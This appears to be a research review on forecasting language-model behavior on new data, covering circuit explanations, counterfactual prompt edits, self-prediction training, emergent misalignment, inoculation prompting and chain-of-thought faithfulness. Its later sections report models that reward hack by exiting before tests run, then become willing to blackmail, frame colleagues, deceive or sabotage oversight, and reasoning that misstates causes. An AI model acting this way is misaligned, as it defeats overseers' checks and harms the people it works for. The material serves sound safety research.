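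- Would a particular change have made the model refuse a particular request that it had already granted? This requires, in addition, a model of the computation that specifies what would have stayed the same.

Even if a forecaster can read refusal from a layer, the model may not use that layer to decide whether to refuse. Joshi and colleagues also argue that success on well-chosen test tasks carries over to other cases only if the tests rule out internal explanations that would pass them but fail elsewhere.

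But they also describe limits on what interventions can show. Even if changing one component makes a model refuse on the tested prompts, changing another might have the same effect, and the result might not hold for a new kind of prompt. Lee and colleagues add that changing one internal feature often affects several behaviors, and that the same change can have different effects on similar inputs. Good causal tests also take a lot of work, because researchers may need many carefully targeted ablations to separate the possible explanations.

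Li and colleagues draw a parallel with genetics, where researchers learned from correlations that people with red hair tolerate painkillers differently. Editing a gene can disturb other processes, even though it seems more rigorous than studying correlations. The gene-editing method CRISPR can activate p53, a protein that suppresses tumors, so cells with faulty p53 are more likely to survive editing. A cancer researcher who studies the surviving cells may mistake the effects of faulty p53 for those of the edited gene. Flattening every attention head in a network is an even less precise intervention than editing a gene.

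### Realism and instrumentalism

Li and colleagues defend their approach by appealing to instrumentalism, an old position in the philosophy of science. Instrumentalists hold that the purpose of concepts such as quarks and gravity is to predict what we can observe, so a quark might be just a convenient variable in a theory, whereas realists hold that such concepts refer to real things and forces. Some people take the instrumentalist view of beliefs and desires, which can help predict what a person will do even if nothing in the brain corresponds to them. Li and colleagues likewise treat hierarchical structure as part of their own model of a network, and consider it good enough if it predicts the network's answers.

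This explains why they don't insist on finding the true mechanism, but causes still matter. A correlation may be enough to predict how a trained model will answer `())(`, but not how models would answer if developers changed the training to produce more sign-matching heads. Those answers would be just as observable, so an instrumentalist who wants to predict the effects of such a change still needs causal evidence.

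Some of the disagreement is over the word "faithful". Researchers usually call an explanation faithful if it matches what the model computes, and they test this by intervening on the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead calls an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs. The claim that sign-matching heads produce NESTED answers could fail the intervention test and still help an observer make those predictions.

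### Choosing a measurement

A forecaster choosing among finished models can often rely on a correlation between a measured structure and a behavior without knowing whether the structure causes the behavior. She should check the correlation on models with similar training whose out-of-distribution behavior she knows, and check it again when the training recipe changes.

Causal variables are a better starting point for flagging one model's doubtful answers when the data shifts, if the forecaster knows enough about the algorithm to find them. Unlike an ordinary correctness probe, counterfactual simulation also needs no examples of wrong answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that when two internal features have similar control over the answer, researchers should prefer the one that better predicts whether answers are right.

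Anyone who wants to repair a model or change its training needs evidence from interventions, preferably on the kind of data where the behavior matters. A developer who knew only that sign-matching heads correlate with NESTED might have tried to strengthen those heads. But in the models where Li and colleagues identified them on OOD strings, flattening attention did more to promote the rule.

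## Why do explanations that fit familiar data fail on new data?

To explain a model, researchers usually replace it with something simpler, such as a small circuit or a few directions in its internal state. They then check, mostly on familiar data, that the simpler version gives the same answers as the model. In an early paper on the limits of this check, *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) found that a simplified version could match the original closely on familiar data and still behave differently on new data. Later researchers have looked for the causes and tried to build explanations that are more accurate on new data.

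### Simplified copies of a model

Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket. After `[({})`, for example, the next closing bracket must be `]`. The nesting depth is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, so in this string it goes 1, 2, 3, 2, 1. The bracket to close is the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. The models seemed to use this method, with the first layer computing the depth and an attention head in the second layer finding the matching bracket.

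An attention head compares a list of numbers for the current position (the query) with a list for each position it can draw on (the keys). The researchers simplified the second-layer head in three ways:

- Dimensionality reduction kept only the directions along which the keys and queries varied most in 1,000 training strings.
- Clustering replaced each key and query with the center of a group of similar ones.
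- One-hot attention put all of the head's weight on the position it favored most.

A simplified model with keys and queries cut from 32 dimensions to four agreed with the original almost 100% of the time on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On new patterns, it often disagreed with the original, which was still nearly perfect. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, the original got about 75% of the brackets right. A version with eight dimensions did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original succeeded. Forecasts based on these simplified models would have underestimated how well the original handles new data. A version with one-hot attention matched the original well except on the deeper strings, where it did slightly better, so forecasts based on it would have been slightly too high.

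The simplified keys and queries still distinguished odd depths from even ones, but they blurred finer differences. After `[({})`, a model that confused depth 1 with depth 3 would write `}` instead of `]`. Choosing the directions from more varied data might help, but a feature that accounts for little of the variation can still matter for new data.

Part of the gap arose without a distribution shift. The strings with familiar patterns were all short. When Friedman and colleagues drew fresh strings in the same way as the training data, almost all had new patterns, and the results were nearly the same as on long strings with new patterns. So the simplified models were already unreliable on typical in-distribution (ID) strings, and testing them on short ones had hidden this.

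Like the deeper strings, the new programming languages in a second experiment were a real shift from the training data. In this experiment, models trained on Java predicted the next character of code. The researchers simplified one attention head that helps the model repeat words from earlier in the code. On these repeated words, the simplified model kept 75% of the original's correct predictions in Java, but as few as 61% in languages it had not seen. Deeper nesting in Java produced no noticeable gap, so a simplification that fails under one shift may work under another.

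### Parts that change their role

A description of a component can be correct on familiar data but wrong on new data because the component itself behaves differently. In the parentheses task, Li and colleagues found that 25% of the heads that were sign-matching on in-distribution strings consistently favored positions with nesting violations on out-of-distribution (OOD) strings. Sign-matching heads should favor positions without violations on every OOD string. They saw no violation-detecting heads switch in the other direction.

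This may help explain why flattening attention affected OOD accuracy differently depending on whether the researchers identified the sign-matching heads on ID or OOD strings. The heads identified on ID strings include some that favor violations on OOD strings, which probably helps the model follow NESTED, and others that hinder it.

A component's importance can also change between familiar and new data. The effect of flattening attention on in-distribution (ID) accuracy was only weakly related to its effect on out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Some one-layer models applied the FIRST-SYMBOL heuristic only to OOD strings, so even a complete explanation of their ID answers would have left it out.

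Neuroscientists have had the same problem. They used to study the retina with simple bars and grids, but some retinal neurons respond only to an object that moves differently from its background. As Friedman and colleagues point out, experiments with simple patterns could never have revealed what those neurons do.

### Several explanations for one behavior

Just as training data can fit several strategies, a model's behavior on familiar data can fit several explanations of how the model works. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this with networks so small that they could check the possible explanations one by one. Their main example computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs, $a$ and $b$, is true. Two possible algorithms are

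- "$a$ or $b$", but not "$a$ and $b$"
- "$a$ and not $b$", or "$b$ and not $a$"

In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, 85 different circuits reproduced the network's answers perfectly. Each circuit's neurons had an average of 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The researchers also started with two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where interchange interventions always gave the required answer. They found 159 matches, with at least one for each algorithm. Even perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) therefore doesn't determine which algorithm the network uses.

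Larger networks had more explanations. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, at least up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one in these experiments.

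Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation may not need to be unique if its purpose is to predict. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different quantities but make identical predictions. A forecaster can likewise use any of several explanations if they all predict the same answers on the new data. The XOR experiment can't show how often explanations would agree on new data, because it has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, and all the explanations fit all four.

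### Circuits that depend on the examples

Researchers find a circuit by running the model on a set of examples, and a different set can produce a different circuit. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, give two reasons. First, even a new batch of the same kind of example changes the circuit somewhat, though they reduced this variation considerably with a better discovery method. Second, prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits, so collecting more examples with the same template won't reveal the others. Because people can phrase a task in countless ways, they suspect that one comprehensive circuit for it may be hard to find.

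The circuit that a discovery method finds also depends on the method's settings. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that for one task, changing two settings produced a circuit with an overlap of only 0.086 with the typical one, where 1 would mean identical circuits. If both circuits had 100 connections, they would share about 16.

### Do different circuits do different things?

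Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that different-looking circuits may still do the same thing. They gave language models five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again. The models had to continue with the target. The researchers drew the words for each prompt from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. For each condition, they searched for circuits three times in each of five Pythia models, which have 70 million to 1.4 billion weights.

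The average overlap between circuits from different bands ranged from 0.37 to 0.76, depending on the model. The overlap between circuits from the same band was only slightly higher, at 0.39 to 0.80, so the differences between bands are weak evidence that the models process rare and common words differently.

To test whether the differences mattered, Makou and colleagues started with the connections found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own condition and by 73 points on the others, so 97% of the benefit transferred. In the other models, 81% to 96% transferred. A connection that served only rare words should have helped much less with common ones.

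The researchers also checked that their test could detect a real difference. They trained tiny transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to give a memorized answer after another. In six of these models, they confirmed by ablation that the two tasks depended on different parts. In those models, connections specific to one task gave no benefit on the other.

Smaller differences are harder to rule out. The test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage on a circuit's own band only if the advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. All five models showed a statistically significant advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points. Makou and colleagues attribute it to their method of disabling connections, which replaced each signal with one from a scrambled prompt. The advantage disappeared when they replaced the signals with zeros, but this left almost no gain to compare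 in the three largest models. When they used average signals, the advantage in those models was larger (5 to 7 points) but not significant. The models probably don't have separate mechanisms for rare and common words, but they may have a little specialization.

Whole circuits did not always transfer well, either. In the largest model, circuits found with more common words got only 72% of the prompts with rarer words right, although the full model was at least 93% accurate on every word-frequency band. A forecaster relying on one of those circuits would have predicted a drop in accuracy that did not happen. Makou and colleagues think the circuits for common words transferred poorly because they were smaller. Circuits also transferred broadly in a second task, matching verbs to singular or plural subjects, but there the ones for common words usually transferred slightly better than those for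 rare words.

In both tasks, the kind of prompt stayed the same while the words changed. These results are compatible with Wu, Tonin and Cevher's finding that rewording a prompt can activate a different circuit.

### Keeping only the stable parts

Anani and colleagues make the circuit they find less dependent on the choice of examples by discarding components that appear only with some sets of examples. To find the circuit an image classifier uses to recognize crocodiles, for instance, a researcher takes a set of crocodile pictures, deletes each one with a probability of 60%, and finds a circuit from the rest. She repeats this 1,000 times, starting from the full set each time, and keeps only the components that appear in more than about 95% of the circuits.

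The guarantee concerns what would happen if she had started with slightly different pictures. If one picture changes, there is a 60% chance that a given trial deletes it, in which case the change makes no difference. A component with at least a 95% chance of selection in the original trials must therefore have at least a 0.95 − 0.40 = 55% chance with the changed set, which is still a majority. With two changed pictures, a trial deletes both only 36% of the time, and 0.95 − 0.64 is only 31%, so the guarantee no longer holds. In general, if $p$ is the deletion probability and $\tau$ is the required share of circuits, the number of changes it covers is

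$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor.$$

For $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, this gives $r = 1$. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence, allowing for the limited number of trials. Larger sets of examples allow more deletion, so the guarantee covers more changes, up to 59 in the paper's experiments.

Anani and colleagues found circuits for 100 ImageNet classes in the image classifier ResNet-101 and tested them on ImageNet and four out-of-distribution collections. They disabled everything outside each circuit and measured how often the circuit recognized pictures of its class.

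| Test pictures | Full network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-C | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| ImageNet-O | 81% | 93% | 98% |

The certified circuits were smaller and more accurate than ordinary ones. They seem to leave out some misleading cues. Many of the neurons discarded for digital watches, for example, responded to hands and wrists.

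But the certified circuits predict the network's behavior poorly. On ImageNet-A they classified 94% of images correctly and the full network only 7%, so they don't explain why the network fails. The accuracy figures are also easy to inflate, because each circuit was tested only on pictures of its own class, and a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. Each method's reported results also come from the circuit size that worked best on that collection, which someone without labeled OOD data couldn't have chosen.

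The guarantee covers only small changes to the examples used to find the circuit. On a new kind of data, the kept components may play a different role, and the discarded ones may affect the network's answers.

### Checks before making a forecast

A forecaster can check an explanation without knowing the right answers to new inputs, because the explanation only has to match what the model does. If the explanation produces its own answers, as a circuit or a simplified model does, she can compare them with the full model's answers on each input. It should match the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. She should run this check under a different shift from the one she wants to forecast, since running the model on the target data would already show her how it behaves there. For example, she could test an explanation on deeper strings before using it to forecast behavior on longer ones.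 She can also check whether attention heads still favor the same kinds of positions.

A researcher who finds a circuit should repeat the discovery with new examples and different wordings. Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs, or five for models with a billion weights or more, and keeping the connections that appear in most of them. She should then test the circuit with every connection outside it disabled. Many studies instead keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit. In the word-copying task, this made the set of connections shared by all five conditions look 22 to 85 percentage points more accurate than it was.

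If several explanations pass these tests, she can look for an input on which they predict different answers and run the model on it. For example, EQUAL-COUNT and NESTED predict different answers for `())(`. If the explanations agree on all the kinds of input she cares about, she doesn't need to choose between them.

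## Can strategies be used to forecast the behavior of large language models?

Huang and colleagues could look for signs of error in Llama's answers about prices because they already had a likely algorithm for the task. Nobody has such an algorithm for most of what large language models do. A forecaster might still learn something about a model's strategy by examining its internal states, asking it about itself, studying how it was trained or reading the reasoning it writes before answering.

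### Would a different prompt have changed the answer?

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reading a model's internal states helps predict its behavior. It introduces CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a procedure that finds odd behavior in a model's ordinary answers and looks for the cause by editing the prompt.

In one case, Google's model Gemma-3-27B misread a short function called `randomNum`, whose two inputs were named `max` and `min`. Given 10 and 2, the function returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but in 26 of 30 answers Gemma treated the first number as the upper limit and gave the wrong range. When CHIVE renamed the inputs `a` and `b`, only 1 of 30 answers contained the mistake. Gemma had apparently relied on the names, a shortcut that works for most code.

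The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations.
2. Have a second language model read the answers and pick out unexpected behavior.
3. Have that model edit the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measure how often the behavior occurs after each edit.
4. Have a judge, also a language model, rate how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

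Karvonen and colleagues then turned the experiments into a forecasting test. The forecaster, another language model, sees the original prompt, the answer and one proposed edit, and estimates the probability that the edit would change the rate of the behavior by at least 30 percentage points. The measured rates determine the correct answer. To exclude borderline cases, the researchers used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or at most 15.

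Some forecasters could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations, the numbers that make up its internal state. A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into features, each with a short description. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary sentences, and an activation oracle answers questions about it. The table shows the AUROC on 1,294 proposed edits to Gemma's prompts.

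| Forecaster | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two of them made Gemini's forecasts clearly worse. The result was the same with a second target model, with more tool calls, and with prompts that another model had optimized overnight.

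The tools changed some of the forecasts. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals, but the user had not named a streamer. Gemma filled in "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated function. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so Opus wrongly concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and that changing the default would not affect its choice. Opus had given the right answer from the transcript alone. In other cases the descriptions corrected a wrong forecast, and overall the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

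The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but rarely the connection between them. The cause appeared explicitly in the natural-language autoencoder's output for only three of the 479 edits that changed Gemma's behavior.

This result doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues' success with counterfactual simulation, because CHIVE's forecasters could read activations but not change them. Karvonen and colleagues ruled out interventions because intervening would come close to running the experiment itself. They also didn't test circuits or attention patterns. The causes were all in the visible prompt, where a capable reader has a good chance of finding them.

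*Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the researchers' own summary, recommends treating causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive. One of the researchers adds that the tools may be more useful when a behavioral test is impractical. For example, a model might refrain from harm only because it suspects it is being tested, and it is hard to build a convincing scenario in which it could seriously hurt someone.

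### Training models to predict themselves

Karvonen and colleagues had more success using the experiments as training data. They trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, on roughly 37,000 and 40,000 claims, respectively, about how edits affect their own behavior. On new cases, both models predicted about as well as Opus did from the same transcripts, with AUROCs within 0.03 of Opus's. This was also true for transcripts from an automated auditing tool, which were unlike the training conversations.

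The training also carried over to a different kind of test. The researchers added hints to questions, such as the user's opinion on who was at fault in a dispute, or a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer to an exam question. In every test case the model gave the answer the hint suggested, but the hint had changed the model's answer in only half of them. The table shows how often each forecaster said that removing the hint would change the answer.

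| Forecaster | Opinion: hint mattered | Opinion: hint did not matter | Exam: hint mattered | Exam: hint did not matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Opus, about Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
| Opus, about Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 3% | 62% | 3% |

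Before training, the smaller model answered yes to almost everything and the larger one almost never did. Training made both more accurate, but the larger model still missed most of the cases in which an opinion had influenced its answer.

These models may not have been examining themselves. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model of the same size on claims about themselves and on claims about each other. Each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own. They seem to have learned how a particular model tends to behave, which another model can learn from the same examples.

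A newer study, *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), reached a different conclusion. It describes a version of Qwen3.6-27B with an extra "observer" role that answers questions about what the model has done or will do. The observer had a mean AUROC of 0.907 on tests of whether the model had done things like lie or give in to a user's opinion. An external model that read the transcripts scored 0.828, an activation oracle 0.796, and the original model, when asked directly, 0.776. Two larger outside models trained on the observer's data scored 0.684 and 0.647.

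The researchers take this last comparison as evidence that the observer benefits from sharing the model's weights. But the two outsiders also did much worse than the external reader, which had no such training, so they may have done badly because the training didn't suit them. The observer also did only about as well as another external reader, GLM-5.3, when both reasoned before answering. The tests used finished conversations, so they mostly measured detection rather than forecasting. Some questions do require a kind of forecast, though. For example, recognizing that a user's opinion swayed the model requires estimating what the model would have said without it, and the observer's advantage on that test was among its largest.

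### When narrow training changes behavior broadly

Developers often fine-tune a finished model on a narrow task and want to know beforehand what else will change. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice, although the training data contained nothing of the kind (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). This effect, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in many other situations, is called emergent misalignment.

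Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside OpenAI's model GPT-4o. They fine-tuned it on insecure code or on bad advice about a single subject, such as health or car maintenance, and compared each result with the original:

1. They ran both models on the same 44 prompts and used a sparse autoencoder to measure how active each of 2.1 million features was.
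2. They kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
3. They steered the models with each feature, which means adding its direction to the internal state or subtracting it. They kept the ten features that most increased misalignment in the original model and reduced it in the fine-tuned ones.
4. They read the texts that activated these ten features most.

The most influential feature responded to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several other features responded to sarcasm. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate such characters during its original training. Giving bad advice about cars fits these characters, so fine-tuning on that advice strengthens the model's tendency to imitate them, including their other habits.

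The rise in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others. This result was partly circular, because the researchers had ranked the features by how much they rose in nine of the misaligned models. But the feature was also active in misaligned models not used in the ranking, such as those trained on subtly wrong advice. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four other models. Steering an aligned model with just one of these features made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned.

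To test whether the feature gives a warning before behavioral tests do, Wang and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of good and bad examples. When only 5% of the examples were bad, the feature rose substantially, but the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Scores rose above zero only at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The feature therefore gave an early warning about the training data, since higher proportions of bad examples did cause misalignment. For the models trained on 5% bad data, however, the warning was a false alarm according to that test.

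The test may have missed some misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and also found almost no misalignment with standard questions. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code examples. With this instruction, 22.3% of the answers from GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code were misaligned. Models trained on only 5% insecure code also showed some misalignment. The feature that rose at 5% in Wang and colleagues' models might therefore have reflected a tendency that needed the right cue to appear. This is only a guess, because the two groups used different harmless data.

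Wang and colleagues have somewhat better evidence from a model trained to cheat on programming problems. It also scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the activation of its toxic persona feature rose, and other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. The feature had been chosen for a different kind of misbehavior but still helped to detect this one.

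Dubiński and colleagues' other experiments suggest a way to forecast where such behavior will appear without looking inside the model. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. Someone who knows the training data can guess that cues from the bad examples will trigger misalignment, and test those cues first.

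### The same behavior under different instructions

The instructions in training prompts also affect how a behavior generalizes. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then answered unrelated questions in capitalized Spanish too. The researchers repeated the training with "You always speak in Spanish" added to every prompt. When they left that instruction out after training, the model answered in English, often still in capitals. They call the method inoculation prompting because asking for an unwanted trait during training makes it less likely to appear later.

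The same method reduced emergent misalignment. When the training prompts for the insecure code included "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the model still learned to write insecure code but showed much less misalignment elsewhere. A prompt describing the flaws in the code also worked, but one with similar wording and no mention of flaws did not, so the effect depends on what the instruction means.

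Tan and colleagues think this happens because the instruction makes the training answers less surprising. When a prompt requests evil behavior, the model already gives bad code a higher probability, so training changes its general behavior less. If this is right, a forecaster could use how surprising the training answers are to the model, given their prompts, to estimate how far a behavior will spread.

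In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing the task properly. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes that study and repeats its main result with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Jose and Stastny gave the model programming problems with faulty tests, which it could pass only by cheating, for instance by ending the program before the tests ran. Models that learned to cheat also became more willing to blackmail people or frame a colleague. When the training prompt said that reward hacking counted as aligned behavior in this case, the models cheated as before but behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never learned to cheat.

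A replication at the UK AI Security Institute had less clear results. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Golechha, Black and Bloom report that their models learned to cheat consistently but became misaligned only in some runs. Models whose prompts asked them to cheat had the highest average misalignment, the opposite of what Anthropic had found. But the rates were low and the margins of error wide, so the result is weak evidence either way.

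These experiments resemble the one in which students learned to sort feathers in different ways. Models can also learn the same behavior from the same kind of examples and differ only in new situations. In both cases, an observer could forecast the difference from the training setup.

But the reasons seem to differ. The students' tasks required different knowledge of the categories, whereas an inoculation prompt doesn't change what the model has to write. The effect also depends on the prompt being absent later. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against a Hitler persona with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In the runs where this worked, the models almost never gave their name as Hitler without the instruction, but did so nearly every time with it. Models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. Even the opposite instruction, never to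 adopt unexpected characters, brought the persona back in many answers.

Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model before training rather than during it. They trained Llama on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests. Afterward the model described cheating favorably, defended this view in debate and rated its own cheating more highly. Anyone forecasting from these stated beliefs would have expected the model to stay well behaved after learning to cheat.

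Instead, the model with the documents became more misaligned than one without them. On a scale where 1 is the worst, its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five ordinary runs. Some of the difference existed before the model learned to cheat, but most of the remaining tests showed the same pattern.

Documents that taught a new association had the expected effect. After reading that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences, a model that learned to cheat gave more consequentialist answers to moral questions. Jose and Stastny suspect that the first set of documents failed because the model already associated cheating with bad character, and the documents changed what it said about cheating without changing that association. They tested only one model and one set of programming problems.

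### Does written reasoning reveal the strategy?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought is the easiest place to look for a strategy, and it is sometimes informative. Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for giving bad advice and found that it began to mention other characters in its reasoning, including a "bad boy persona". Models rewarded for giving good advice did this much less often.

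A model's written reasoning may also help forecast its behavior. When Karvonen and colleagues ran CHIVE on a model that reasoned before answering, the forecaster with only the transcript had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.81 in the test without reasoning. But the two tests covered different behaviors, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the reasoning. As before, adding the activation tools made no difference.

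A model's reasoning can also give the wrong cause for its choice. In one case, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and wrote in its reasoning that the show was a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 answers. A forecaster who believed the stated reason would have expected the new order to make no difference.

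In another case, the model's reasoning didn't show why its answers departed from the request. A user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator, but 29 of 30 answers portrayed him as a peace-seeking president, in line with his real reputation. In 27 of the 30, the model planned the timeline's politics in its reasoning but never mentioned how to portray Wilson. When the researchers gave the character a fictional name, only 3 of 30 answers made him peace-seeking, so the model's knowledge of the real Wilson apparently outweighed the request.

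Karvonen and colleagues chose these examples to show what can happen, so they don't show how often reasoning is misleading. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* cites evidence from OpenAI that reasoning is becoming harder to monitor as models become more capable, which would make reasoning a less reliable basis for forecasts.

### Forecasting failures on olympiad problems

Entrants in the mathematics competition organized by Štefánik and colleagues forecast whether a model that solved a problem will fail on altered versions of it. For each problem, mathematicians write the solution as a short program that computes the answer from the problem's numbers. In one example, the program takes the side lengths of a triangle and computes the length of a segment inside it. The organizers can then change the side lengths, recompute the answer and check whether a model that solved the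 original also solves the new versions.

The organizers leave out unclear cases, such as models that solve the original only some of the time. They planned to use 180 problems, half of them never published, so that entrants are less likely to mistake a memorized solution for a robust one. Thirty of the problems stay hidden for the final test.

The organizers expect about 240 test cases from at least eight models. For a system with about 70% accuracy, the margin of error would be roughly 6 points either way, and somewhat more because many cases share a problem or a model. A method based on a model's mechanisms would therefore need to reach the high seventies to clearly beat the confidence baseline's 69%.
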